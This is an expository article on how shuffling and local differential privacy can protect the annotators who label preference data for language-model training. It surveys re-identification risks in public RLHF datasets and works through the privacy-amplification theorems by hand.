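# Shuffling and the anonymity of annotators in human feedback data

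## What shuffling is meant to hide, and from whom

Shuffling, in data privacy, means removing the senders' identifiers from a set of records and then putting the records in random order. Someone who reads the result should be able to see what people submitted, but not who submitted what. Researchers study the technique in cryptography and in the private collection of statistics. It might also protect the people who help to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers ask these people, called annotators, to compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. An annotator may be a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user. The recorded judgement is called a preference label, and the prompt and its two answers are together called an item.

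An annotator may not want others to trace a label back to them. How much shuffling helps depends on what else the record contains. Here is an invented record before and after shuffling.

| Field | As collected | After deleting the code and permuting the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Should my country take in more refugees?" | unchanged |
| Answer A | argues for a stricter limit | unchanged |
| Answer B | argues for a higher intake | unchanged |
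| Chosen answer | B | unchanged |
| Annotator code | K-2071 | deleted |
| Time | 12 May, 09:41:17 | unchanged |
| Comment | "I taught newly arrived children for six years and A gets the schools wrong." | unchanged |
| Position in the file | row 318 of 5,000 | row 4,102 of 5,000 |

The code K-2071 is a pseudonym. It replaces a name but stays the same across all of one annotator's records, so anyone with the file can collect them. Deleting the code removes that link between the records. Shuffling the rows removes a weaker clue, their order, which matters because neighbouring rows often come from one sitting. But a reader can restore the original order by sorting the file by the time column, and the comment still describes a former teacher of refugee children.

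The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about leaks of sensitive information by AI agents, chose the better of two responses and had to explain the choice in their own words, at a minimum length. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much text can reveal about its writer. They gave a language model with web access the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), at a cost of one to four dollars a profile, and about nine in ten of its identifications were right. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, by the researchers' own judgement of the matches. The forum users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than most. A single sentence in a comment field also carries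 far less information than a posting history, but a few hundred comments under one pseudonym could reveal much more.

### How labels train a model, and why they can be sensitive

Preference labels are usually used to train a language model through a reward model, a program that scores answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising a sum with one term per label. The language model, or policy, then learns to produce answers that score well without drifting too far from where it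 started. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the policy from the same labels. Neither calculation uses the annotator's identity, and a sum is the same in any order, so in theory a developer loses nothing by training on shuffled records.

A choice between two chatbot answers is often too trivial to need protection, but it can reflect the person who made it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a preference label as a "situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality, and the annotator is part of that situation. In a related task, crowd workers for *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) sorted election-related social media posts into categories. The associations between their political ideology and the categories they used were generally small, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to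 1) of 0.27 for "speculation" and 0.17 for "hate speech". One label is therefore poor evidence of anyone's politics, though many labels from the same person are better evidence. For this reason, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains models to imitate individual annotators, warns that repeated behaviour may reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns and that nobody should use such models to infer private attributes.

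What a record reveals about an annotator also depends on the subject of the item. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that labels on financial advice may reveal an investor's strategy and appetite for risk. Cho and Sun describe a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease who asks a chatbot about changing medication. If the engineer also picks the better answer, the record discloses the diagnosis whichever answer they pick, so adding noise to the label would not hide it.

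Paid annotators may need to hide that they disagree with their employer. In February 2025 Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a document that advised the "tutors" who train the AI company xAI's chatbot against "activism" centred on politics and climate. Four workers thought the training methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and the staff who talked to reporters asked for anonymity to avoid professional reprisal. A tutor who follows their convictions instead of the guidelines when labelling leaves a record of the same disagreement in the company's files.

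### Differential privacy, with and without a trusted party

The usual yardstick for protection is differential privacy. Cheu, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, explain it as a promise about attackers: whatever they learn from the output, they would have learned nearly the same thing if the dataset had not contained a given person's data. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and a randomised procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

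Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's data can make an output at most 10.5% more likely. At ε = 1 it can make an output up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 5 up to 148 times, which is a weak guarantee. The small probability δ allows for rare failures.

Whom the annotator has to trust depends on who adds the noise. In the central model, a server collects the true labels and adds noise to the results it computes from them, so everyone must trust the server. In the local model, each annotator's own device runs a local randomiser, a procedure that adds noise of known distribution before anything leaves the device. No message may be more than e^ε₀ times as likely from one input as from another, where the local privacy parameter ε₀ sets the strength of the protection. Annotators don't have to trust anyone else, but the results are less accurate. For a simple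 count over n people, Cheu and colleagues give an error of the order of 1/ε in the central model and at least √n/ε in the local one.

The shuffled model sits between the two. Each person randomises a message and sends it to a shuffler, which passes all the messages on in random order to an analyser. Without this permutation, it would be the local model. People must trust the shuffler to permute the messages honestly and keep the order secret, but they need not trust the analyser. A chain of servers can act as the shuffler, with each server removing a layer of encryption and permuting the messages again, and only one of them needs to be honest.

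"Message" here covers everything an annotator submits in one report. Cho and Sun observe that much of the work on preference data protects only the label and treats the prompt and answers as public, which suits a hired annotator who did not write the prompt. Their own method protects the whole record for the sake of users like the engineer with Parkinson's. Under either definition, sending a free-text comment with a randomised label weakens the protection, because a comment praising answer B reveals the preference that the noise on the label was meant to hide.

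### Randomised response

For a choice between two answers the standard local randomiser is randomised response, which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies to preference labels. The device reports the true choice with probability

e^ε₀ / (e^ε₀ + 1)

and the opposite choice otherwise. At ε₀ = 1 that is 2.718/3.718, so the device reports the truth with probability 0.73 and the opposite with probability 0.27. The ratio of the two is e, exactly the limit that ε₀ = 1 sets.

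Suppose an observer thinks an annotator is equally likely to prefer A or B, and then sees the annotator send the message "B". The observer should now put 73% on B. An observer who was already 90% sure of B, and who sees the message "A", should still put about 77% on B, because in either case the coin may have determined the message.

The developer can correct for the noise in the total. If 700 of 1,000 annotators prefer B, about 592 messages will be for B. The developer subtracts the 269 that would be expected if nobody preferred B, then divides by 0.46 (the difference between the two probabilities), which gives an estimate of about 700. The noise will typically make this estimate too high or too low by about 30.

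### What can go wrong for an annotator

Re-identification means picking out which shuffled message came from a given person. Label disclosure means learning what that person answered, whether or not the attacker finds the message. An attacker may also learn only that the person took part. These harms can occur separately, so a method that prevents one may not prevent another.

*Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) defines re-identification as guessing the position of the target's message in the shuffled list. Its example is an election in which one voter is sure to choose candidate A or B and everyone else is sure to choose neither. Shuffling the ballots does not hide that voter's, because it is the only one marked A or B. The equivalent in preference data would be a comment in a language that only one annotator writes.

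A shuffled file can disclose an annotator's label even when nobody can re-identify her row. Suppose fifty annotators label the same item and all choose B. After shuffling, the file holds fifty identical rows, and nobody has better than a 1 in 50 chance of guessing which is hers. But anyone who sees the file and knows that she took part knows that she chose B. If only 48 of the 50 had chosen B, a reader who knew nothing else about her could still be 96% sure that she did.

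Randomised response at ε₀ = 1 would turn the unanimous vote into roughly 37 messages for B and 13 for A. A reader who corrects for the noise would still conclude that nearly everyone preferred B, and that she probably did too. This is not a breach under differential privacy, because the reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the other 49 messages. The definition limits only what her own message adds, so a reader may still learn the opinions of a like-minded group.

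Participation can itself be sensitive, for instance if a project recruits only patients with a certain disease, or if an annotator's main employer forbids outside work. Attackers can look for evidence of it in the trained model as well as in the data. Cho and Sun point to membership inference attacks, which test whether a model's training data included a given person's records. Shuffling does not hide how many messages came in, so someone who knows that the project invited fifty people and counts fifty rows can tell that all of them took part.

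### Who might be looking

Shuffling works best against people who read a released dataset. These attackers see the shuffled rows but no earlier version of the data, so to identify an annotator they must use outside information or tools, such as knowledge of a colleague's writing style, a remark about working on a project last May, or a language model that can search the web.

The laboratory that trains on the labels may be better able to identify the annotators. It often knows which items went out in which batch, and if it employs its annotators directly, as xAI does with its tutors, it also has their names. Whether it holds an unshuffled copy depends on how the labels reach it.

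Many laboratories buy labels from a labelling company, which has to know whom to pay and may know much more. The privacy group noyb published *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* on 27 October 2026, along with five legal complaints. It says that the company Scale AI has more than 900,000 freelancers on its platform Outlier, who write prompts and rank answers, and that they must pass a biometric identity check. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Whether or not the company's practices are lawful, shuffling the labels after they have left its systems hides nothing from it. The company also has power over the people it can name. In AlgorithmWatch's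 *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India describes comparing two models' answers for about three days and then losing the account, along with $20 to $30 of expected pay, over an alleged breach of policy. The article does not connect the suspension to particular labels.

If a company publishes a shuffled file but keeps the original table, the shuffling gives no protection against someone who steals the table. Mercor told the experts who work for it, in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded personal information. Mercor supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. Claims that customers' datasets had also leaked were unconfirmed at the time.

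### Shuffling alone, and shuffling after noise

Theorists usually assume a stronger attacker than most of these, the informed adversary, who knows everyone's input except the target's. Against that attacker, the protection depends on whether noise was added to the labels before they were shuffled. *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) treats the two cases separately. We can likewise ask separately what a random permutation does for annotators whose true labels go into it and for those whose labels first pass through a local randomiser.

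How well shuffling protects annotators depends on how much the attacker already knows. Suppose again that there are fifty annotators, and the shuffled file has 31 votes for B and 19 for A. An informed adversary who knows that the other 49 people cast 30 votes for B and 19 for A can subtract to find that the target chose B, so shuffling alone gives no protection. It can protect a good deal against someone who knows only how opinions are distributed in the population, as Su and colleagues note from earlier research.

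When each of the fifty annotators runs randomised response at ε₀ = 1 before the shuffle, the adversary expects 27.8 messages for B if the target chose B and 27.3 if the target chose A. Chance alone moves the count by about 3 in either direction, so subtraction no longer determines the target's choice. With 5,000 annotators, the target's choice still shifts the expected count by about half a vote, but chance moves it by about 31. This is the intuition behind privacy amplification by shuffling, the result that the shuffled collection can have a central ε far below ε₀ when enough people contribute. Only annotators whose labels were randomised before the shuffle gain this extra privacy.

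## How preference labels are collected, pooled and released

Following a label from the hiring of the annotator to the published file shows where a local randomiser could add noise and what a shuffler would have to remove. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes this path for Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta. Its 3,603 annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They made 233,319 choices, each time picking the best of four answers to a prompt.

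*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, an academic dataset about values and controversial subjects. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to contested questions.

### Recruitment and assignment

Meta hired its annotators through a company that Zhang and colleagues describe only as a data labelling platform. The company set hourly pay between $28 and $90 according to the annotator's country and level of education, so it needed to know both, along with payment details, before labelling began. Meta also gave the company target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity, and collected annotators' political orientation. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call, so a support worker may be able to recognise some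 of them.

PRISM's 1,500 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers recruited 300 people in each of the United Kingdom and the United States, matching each sample to the census, and set up 33 separate studies for other countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence, and could decline to answer. They also described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. The researchers asked them not to give a name, address or email.

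OpenAI ran CoVal's survey, training quiz and ranking tasks on its own platform, so it directly received each answer together with a code for the annotator.

The platform then assigns items and must record who received each one. Community Alignment put annotators in queues of 500 people who shared a country and a language. *PrivacyAlign* gave each annotator six random items per assignment. The assignment log matters for shuffling because it remains after codes are deleted from the labels. Anyone with the log can narrow a label's author down to the people who received the item, whether that is eleven people or only one. PRISM had no prompts to assign because participants wrote them all, so each prompt itself points to one person.

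### What accompanies an answer

Annotators for Community Alignment began with prompts Meta had prepared, such as requests for travel tips or career advice, and later wrote their own. Each conversation ran for two to four turns, and the annotator wrote every prompt after the first. The instructions suggested work, religion, family, relationships, politics or culture as subjects. They also told annotators to leave out names, addresses and anything else that could identify them. Following both instructions is hard, because an annotator who describes a divorce or a religious community without naming anyone can still be recognisable to people who know them.

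Annotators record each choice as one of four letters, and in 44% of comparisons they also explain it in writing. The project asked for these explanations in English even from annotators who worked in Hindi or Portuguese, so that the labelling company's managers could check them.

PRISM collected more detailed labels. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" for each of up to four answers, and the software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, and participants scored two more answers at each turn. At the end, they rated the winning model on qualities such as factuality and creativity, and wrote feedback that averaged 29 words.

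A copy of the data on Hugging Face, *prism alignment*, includes a conversation about wealth inequality. Its row contains the participant's ratings, a comment asking for shorter blocks of text, the time (15:55:46 on 22 November 2023) and the session length (401 seconds). In the next row, a participant with the code "user1" asks how to earn extra money to reduce their credit card debt. If the question is genuine, it reveals the debt whatever scores the participant gave, just as a question about medication can reveal a diagnosis.

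CoVal's annotators did not write the prompts, but they had to explain their judgments at length. They ranked the four answers to each prompt twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world, and gave a reason for each ranking. They could also mark answers as unacceptable, with a reason. They said how important the question was and how likely they would be to ask it. They also rated six suggested criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In the published file, fourteen people comment on whether the world should stop eating beef, and two of them write in Spanish.

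All of this is part of the message, and a local randomiser that changed only the chosen letter or the ranking would leave the rest as the annotator wrote it.

### Why organisers keep the codes

Payment is the simplest reason to record who submitted each task. OpenAI paid $60 for the survey and the first five tasks, $30 for each of up to fifteen more, and a $90 bonus to anyone who finished all fifteen within seven days. To award the bonus, it had to count each person's submissions and check their dates. It did not need to know which answers the person preferred, so in principle a payment system could keep a separate list of completed tasks without access to the labels.

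Quality control depends on the labels. Annotators for Community Alignment first completed ten training tasks. About 9% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt, and the project dropped anyone who failed two. Auditors at Meta and managers at the labelling company also graded the explanations from more than 1,000 conversations. In the main phase, they dismissed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. The project removed more than 350 people in all.

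For *PrivacyAlign*, a language model scored every explanation. The researchers then reviewed the annotators with the most flagged explanations and deleted everything submitted by those whose work was poor. They also tracked how long annotators took, to catch people who rushed. Once a shuffler has removed the annotator codes, nobody can find the rest of a careless annotator's labels.

Noise would also make these checks harder. With four possible answers, randomised response at ε₀ = 1 reports the true choice with probability e/(e + 3), about 0.48, and otherwise reports one of the other three at random. A careful annotator would appear to fail more than half of the attention tests. The organisers could switch the noise off for test items, because those answers reveal little about anyone. But on items where the noise stayed on, they could not check whether a written reason matched the annotator's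 real choice unless the reason revealed that choice.

Researchers also want the codes in order to study disagreement. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used eight datasets, for tasks such as detecting hate speech and comparing jokes, to train models that predict how each annotator would label a text. They point out that Black or Asian annotators may find a term offensive that white annotators consider harmless, and that merging everyone's labels into one "correct" answer hides the difference. Shuffled labels would still show that an item divided people 60 to 40, but not whether the same people were in the minority each time. For that, researchers need contributor-level data, in which a pseudonym or similar identifier links each annotator's records.

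Codes also let organisers return to the same people. Hitzig and colleagues report that 685 of CoVal's annotators came back for a second study, in which they saw only conversations they had rated in the first. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants joined a new experiment and consented to have their old and new answers linked (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). Both projects must have kept some way to match an old record to an account through which they could contact the person.

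### Pooling and training

After the checks, the organisers combine the records in one table, and the labels can then be used in several ways. For ordinary preference training, the annotator's code is removed at this point. A choice among four answers typically becomes three training pairs, each containing the winner and one of the other answers. Shuffling these pairs would do little to unlink them, because all three contain the same prompt and winning answer.

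A developer who wants to train a personalised model cannot shuffle away the participants' codes first, because training uses the codes to match each label to the person whose preferences the model is learning. PRISM-X trained one model on everyone's labels together and another that also learned a set of numbers for each participant, which it looked up by the participant's code. Participants liked the personalised model only slightly better than the pooled one.

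OpenAI used CoVal's labels to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It explained in August 2025 that it had compared participants' preferences with the Spec and turned some of the disagreements into proposals for internal review. It then adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. Shuffled labels might have been enough for this work, because it focused on preferences that many participants shared. OpenAI also released the individual records to researchers.

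### What the public files contain

The public version of Community Alignment has 45 fields for each conversation. They include the annotator's code, age group, gender, education, political orientation, ethnicity and country, as well as the prompts, answers, choices and explanations. One field shows which of two collection waves the conversation came from (April to May or September to October 2025), but no field gives its time. Unlike with PRISM, readers cannot restore the original order by sorting on time.

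The demographic fields are more revealing because some groups are very small. Indigenous people make up 0.3% of the 703 Brazilian annotators, or about two people. Someone who knows that an Indigenous acquaintance in Brazil took part, and who trusts the ethnicity field, can narrow the search to about two codes, each linked to everything that annotator wrote and chose.

OpenAI withheld more when it released CoVal. To protect annotators' privacy, it replaced its internal annotator codes with new ones and left out their short self-descriptions. The survey had asked about ethnicity, employment and country of origin, but the published profiles cover only age group, gender, education, country of residence, use of AI, concern about AI and a free-text answer about how a model should behave. The new codes make it harder to match the file with OpenAI's internal records, but they still link each person's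 answers. For example, the same code appears under the question about beef and under one about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens. Small groups remain a problem here too, as only eight of the 1,012 annotators live in Switzerland.

A pseudonymous record can also grow after its release. PRISM-X released 8,473 new conversations linked to participants' profiles from the first study. One of the new experiment's four topics was emotional wellbeing, and the instructions suggested that participants discuss their feelings or ask for advice on stress. Someone who had identified a participant from the 2023 data could now read that person's new conversations as well.

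Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, an older and widely used dataset, come without annotator codes. Each row contains two conversations, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Without codes, a reader can't directly group the rows by annotator. But the annotators wrote the human side of the conversations, and with so much text from so few people, a reader could try to group the rows by writing style.

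OpenAssistant Conversations comes from a 2023 project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages, both prompts and answers, in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. Each message in the public table has its writer's code and a creation time recorded to the microsecond. The volunteers also ranked competing answers, but the table has only one combined rank for each message and no codes for the rankers, so readers can trace the writers far more easily than the rankers. Combining the rankings hides more than shuffling them would, because a shuffled file still contains every individual ranking.

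### How many people label the same item

How much anonymity shuffling can give a label depends on how many people labelled the same item. The examples in the previous section used fifty annotators per item, but most real datasets have far fewer. In PRISM and Anthropic's data, each prompt has one annotator. Training items in *PrivacyAlign* have two to six, and CoVal prompts have about 17 on average.

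In Community Alignment, the number of annotators per item varies. Its 233,319 comparisons come from 90,256 conversations, of which 62,295 opened with a prepared prompt. Only those opening turns could be the same for several annotators, because the annotators wrote everything that followed. At most 62,295 comparisons, or 27%, are therefore on shared items. Barring coincidence, only one annotator saw each item in the other 171,024 comparisons.

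Meta prepared 1,146 shared prompts in English and had them translated, which gives at most 5,730 across the five languages. Dividing the 62,295 conversations among these prompts gives an average of about eleven annotators per prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that 2,582 prompts had at least ten annotators. These prompts account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total.

The median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249 conversations. On average, an annotator labeled about 17 items with prepared prompts and 47 with prompts they had written themselves. A shuffler that removed the annotator codes but left the prompts readable would typically hide each of the 17 labels among those of about eleven people. It would not hide the other 47 from someone who knew who had written the prompts. Mixing the rows of different items would not enlarge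 these groups, since a reader could sort the rows by prompt again.

### Noise, shufflers and private pipelines

In Community Alignment, PRISM, CoVal and *PrivacyAlign*, the organisers or their contractors received each person's answers as entered, under a code. PRISM's software stored the actual position of the slider, and the other three projects collected written reasons that often state the choice. Collection therefore did not follow the local model, and no shuffler separated the annotators from the people who checked their work.

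These four were research projects whose organisers wanted detailed records of individual opinions, so they are weak evidence about commercial practice. A company that collects votes from users of its own chatbot could add noise more easily, because its app could randomise each vote before sending it, and the company has no wages to pay and less need to audit each voter. The four projects don't show whether any company does this.

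The laboratories have disclosed quite a lot about these datasets. Meta has published pay rates, recruitment problems and the number of annotators it dismissed, and OpenAI its payment scheme and the steps it took to clean the data. But these are research datasets, and the labels behind the companies' commercial models may be handled by different organisations or people. Some of what outsiders know about commercial labelling comes from other documents, such as Mercor's notice of its data breach and the complaints against Scale AI. An annotator on a private project cannot infer from Community Alignment or CoVal who will see their labels, or how long anyone will keep the code attached.

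### The datasets compared

In this table, "labels" means comparisons for the first two datasets and Anthropic's, ranked prompts for CoVal, and quality ratings for OpenAssistant.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Annotators per item | Annotator's code in the public file | Personal details in the public file | Text by the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | about 11 on prepared prompts, otherwise 1 | yes | age group, gender, education, politics, ethnicity, country | most prompts; reasons for 44% of choices |
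| PRISM | 1,500 | median 19 | 1 | yes | detailed profile, including religion, ethnicity and marital status | all prompts; values, instructions for an ideal AI, feedback |
| CoVal | 1,012 | mean 18 | mean 17 | yes, replaced before release | age group, gender, education, country, use of AI and concern about it | reasons for every ranking; own criteria |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons | 115 | mean about 1,470 | 1 | no | none | all prompts |
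| OpenAssistant Conversations | more than 13,500 | mean about 34 | up to 12 reviews per message | for writers, not for those who ranked | none, apart from the language of the message | prompts and answers |

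## How shuffling strengthens the privacy of randomised reports

None of the projects in the previous section added noise to labels before collecting them. Suppose Meta had done so for Community Alignment, with each of the 3,603 annotators answering the same yes/no question once. Each annotator's device applies randomised response at ε₀ = 1, and a shuffler passes the messages on in random order. The theorems on privacy amplification by shuffling show how far below 1 the central ε then falls.

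The first of these theorems appeared in 2019. Erlingsson and colleagues proved that shuffling amplifies the privacy of any local randomiser, though their simplest formula requires ε₀ below 1/2 and at least 1,000 people. Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model*, restate it as

ε = 12 · ε₀ · √(log(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of people and the logarithm, like all those below, is natural. With 3,603 people and δ = 10⁻⁶, a local ε₀ of 0.4 becomes a central ε of 0.30. Cheu and colleagues analysed yes/no randomised response in the same year, and Balle and colleagues extended the general result to larger values of ε₀.

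For ε₀ above 1, these results differ mainly in how quickly the central ε grows with ε₀. Apart from constants and a shared factor of √log(1/δ), ε is e^(3ε₀)/√n for Erlingsson and colleagues, e^ε₀/√n for Balle and colleagues, and e^(ε₀/2)/√n for Cheu and colleagues. At ε₀ = 4, the three numerators are about 163,000, 55 and 7.4. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) achieved the slowest growth, e^(ε₀/2), for every local randomiser. No general theorem can improve on that rate, although the constants can be smaller.

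### The theorem

Each of n people holds one input. A random permutation puts the inputs in order, and each then passes through a local randomiser with parameter ε₀. The randomiser may change from one position to the next, and may even depend on the messages already sent. If everyone uses the same randomiser, as in the example, it makes no difference whether the noise or the shuffle comes first. For any δ that satisfies

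ε₀ ≤ log( n / (16 · log(2/δ)) ),

the full list of messages is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε ≤ log( 1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · ( 8·√(e^ε₀ · log(4/δ)) / √n + 8·e^ε₀ / n ) ).

When n is large, the last term hardly matters and ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving ε takes about four times as many people.

The condition sets a minimum number of people, n ≥ 16 · e^ε₀ · log(2/δ). At ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ this is 16 × 2.718 × 14.51, or just over 631, so the theorem applies only with at least 632 people. The minimum rises as the noise gets weaker, because weaker noise means a larger ε₀.

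| ε₀ | Chance that a yes/no message is true | Fewest people for which the theorem holds | ε from the theorem for 3,603 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 383 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 73% | 632 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 88% | 1,716 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 98% | 12,675 | theorem does not apply |

Where the theorem does not apply, people still have the protection of ε₀, which shuffling cannot weaken.

### Hiding among clones

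The proof imagines an informed adversary who wants to tell whether the target's answer was yes or no. It starts from the definition of ε₀. Whatever another annotator's answer is, their device sends any given message with at least e^(−ε₀) times the probability that the target's device would. This holds whether the target's answer is yes or no, so the distribution of the other annotator's messages contains a piece of each:

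R(x) = ½e^(−ε₀) · R(yes) + ½e^(−ε₀) · R(no) + (1 − e^(−ε₀)) · L(x).

R(x) is the distribution of messages from a person whose answer is x, and L(x) is what remains after removing the other two pieces.

The equation describes a random procedure for generating the other annotator's message. With probability e^(−ε₀), the annotator ignores their own answer, tosses a fair coin to choose yes or no, and sends a message as the target would if that were the target's answer. Feldman and colleagues call such a message a clone. Otherwise, the message is drawn from L(x) and does not help hide the target's message. No device runs this procedure, but its messages have the same distribution as the real ones, so any limit on what an adversary can learn from them also holds for the real messages.

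Suppose the adversary has more information than they really would, because every clone and the target's message are each labelled yes-type or no-type. The number of clones, C, follows a binomial distribution with n − 1 trials and probability e^(−ε₀). The number of yes-type clones, A, is binomial with C trials and probability ½. If the target's answer is yes, the adversary counts A + 1 yes-type messages and C − A no-type. If it is no, the counts are A and C − A + 1. Someone who had only these counts and the other people's answers could generate a list with the same distribution as the real shuffled one, so the real list reveals no more about the target than the counts do.

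Suppose the adversary counts *a* yes-type messages and *b* no-type messages. These counts are exactly *a*/*b* times as likely if the target's answer is yes as if it is no, which follows from dividing one binomial probability by the other. With 3,603 people and ε₀ = 1, the target has about 1,325 clones, and the number of yes-type clones typically differs from half of them by about 18. The adversary might therefore count 681 yes-type messages and 645 no-type, a result 1.06 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. With more clones, the ratio is usually closer to 1.

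This still overstates what the adversary learns, because the target's own message is noisy too. For any two inputs, a local randomiser is equivalent to randomised response followed by a step that does not use the input again. Randomised response means reporting the truth with probability (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) and tossing a fair coin otherwise. At ε₀ = 1, the target reports the truth without tossing the coin only 46% of the time, which reduces the ratio of 1.06 to about 1.03. The same fraction multiplies the large bracket in the theorem. Feldman and colleagues derive the bracket by working out how unequal a and b can become, apart from cases with a total probability of at most δ.

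### The privacy blanket

Balle and colleagues had earlier taken a different approach, based on the part of the message distribution that all inputs share. Each possible message has a minimum probability across all inputs, and these minimums add up to γ, the size of the shared part. Dividing each minimum by γ gives a probability distribution that they call the privacy blanket. Each device behaves as if it drew its message from the blanket with probability γ, whatever its input, and otherwise from a distribution that depends on the input.

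In yes/no randomised response at ε₀ = 1, each message has a probability of at least 0.27 whatever the true answer. Adding this minimum for the two messages gives γ = 0.54, and because the minimums are equal, the blanket is a fair coin. For randomised response with k options, γ = k/(e^ε₀ + k − 1). For any local randomiser, γ is at least e^(−ε₀).

That minimum is also the probability of a clone, 0.37 at ε₀ = 1. The clone argument must hold for every local randomiser, so it leaves out some of the cover that randomised response provides. Under this argument, 1,325 of the other 3,602 messages count as clones, but about 1,937 of the 3,602 are in effect coin tosses.

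In their proof for randomised response, Balle and colleagues assume that the adversary knows everyone else's true answer and who answered at random. The adversary can then remove the other people's truthful messages, leaving the random ones and the target's. If the target also answered at random, their message reveals nothing about their true answer. If they answered truthfully, their message is hidden among about 1,937 random ones.

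The extra protection therefore comes from other people's noise, and Balle and colleagues warn that it weakens as more users depart from the protocol. If half of the annotators installed a modified app that sent their true answers, the other half would be protected by half as much noise, and their ε would be about 40% higher. The target's own ε₀ would not change.

In *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*, Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) proved that the blanket gives the best bound obtainable by splitting up distributions in this way. They also found a fast way to compute this bound, which Balle and colleagues had only approximated. In their experiments, their method gave values of ε at least 10% lower than earlier bounds, and up to 50% lower when ε₀ was large and n was small. Tighter bounds have practical value, since Apple and Google have used amplification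 by shuffling to collect statistics from their Covid exposure notification system.

Su and colleagues also describe an error in a later version of the clone argument, the "stronger clone". This version was meant to raise the probability of a clone from e^(−ε₀) to 2/(e^ε₀ + 1), but the proof fails for some randomisers, and Feldman and colleagues published a correction in 2023. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) still lists a formula with the higher probability as valid for every local randomiser. The higher probability is correct for yes/no randomised response, where it equals γ. The formula then requires only 432 people and gives ε = 0.28 for 3,603.

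### One question, 3,603 people

The theorem's formula is easy to check by hand. At ε₀ = 1 the fraction in front is 0.462. With δ = 10⁻⁶, log(4/δ) is 15.2, so the first term in the bracket is 8 × √(2.718 × 15.2)/60.0 = 0.857. The second is 0.006. The result is

ε ≤ log(1 + 0.462 × 0.863) = log(1.399) ≈ 0.34.

An observer who starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely could then become at most 58% sure of the target's answer, except in the rare failures that δ allows. Seeing the target's own message could make the same observer 73% sure.

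For randomised response there is also a more direct calculation. Shuffled yes/no messages contain no information beyond the number of yeses. Changing the target's answer moves the expected number by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Each message has a variance of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, whatever the sender's true answer, so the total has a standard deviation of √(3,603 × 0.197) = 26.6. If we approximate the total by a normal distribution, the target's answer moves the bell curve by μ = 0.462/26.6 = 0.0174 standard deviations. For two bell curves this far apart,

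δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting δ to 10⁻⁶ gives ε ≈ 0.06, at which the observer could become only about 51.5% sure.

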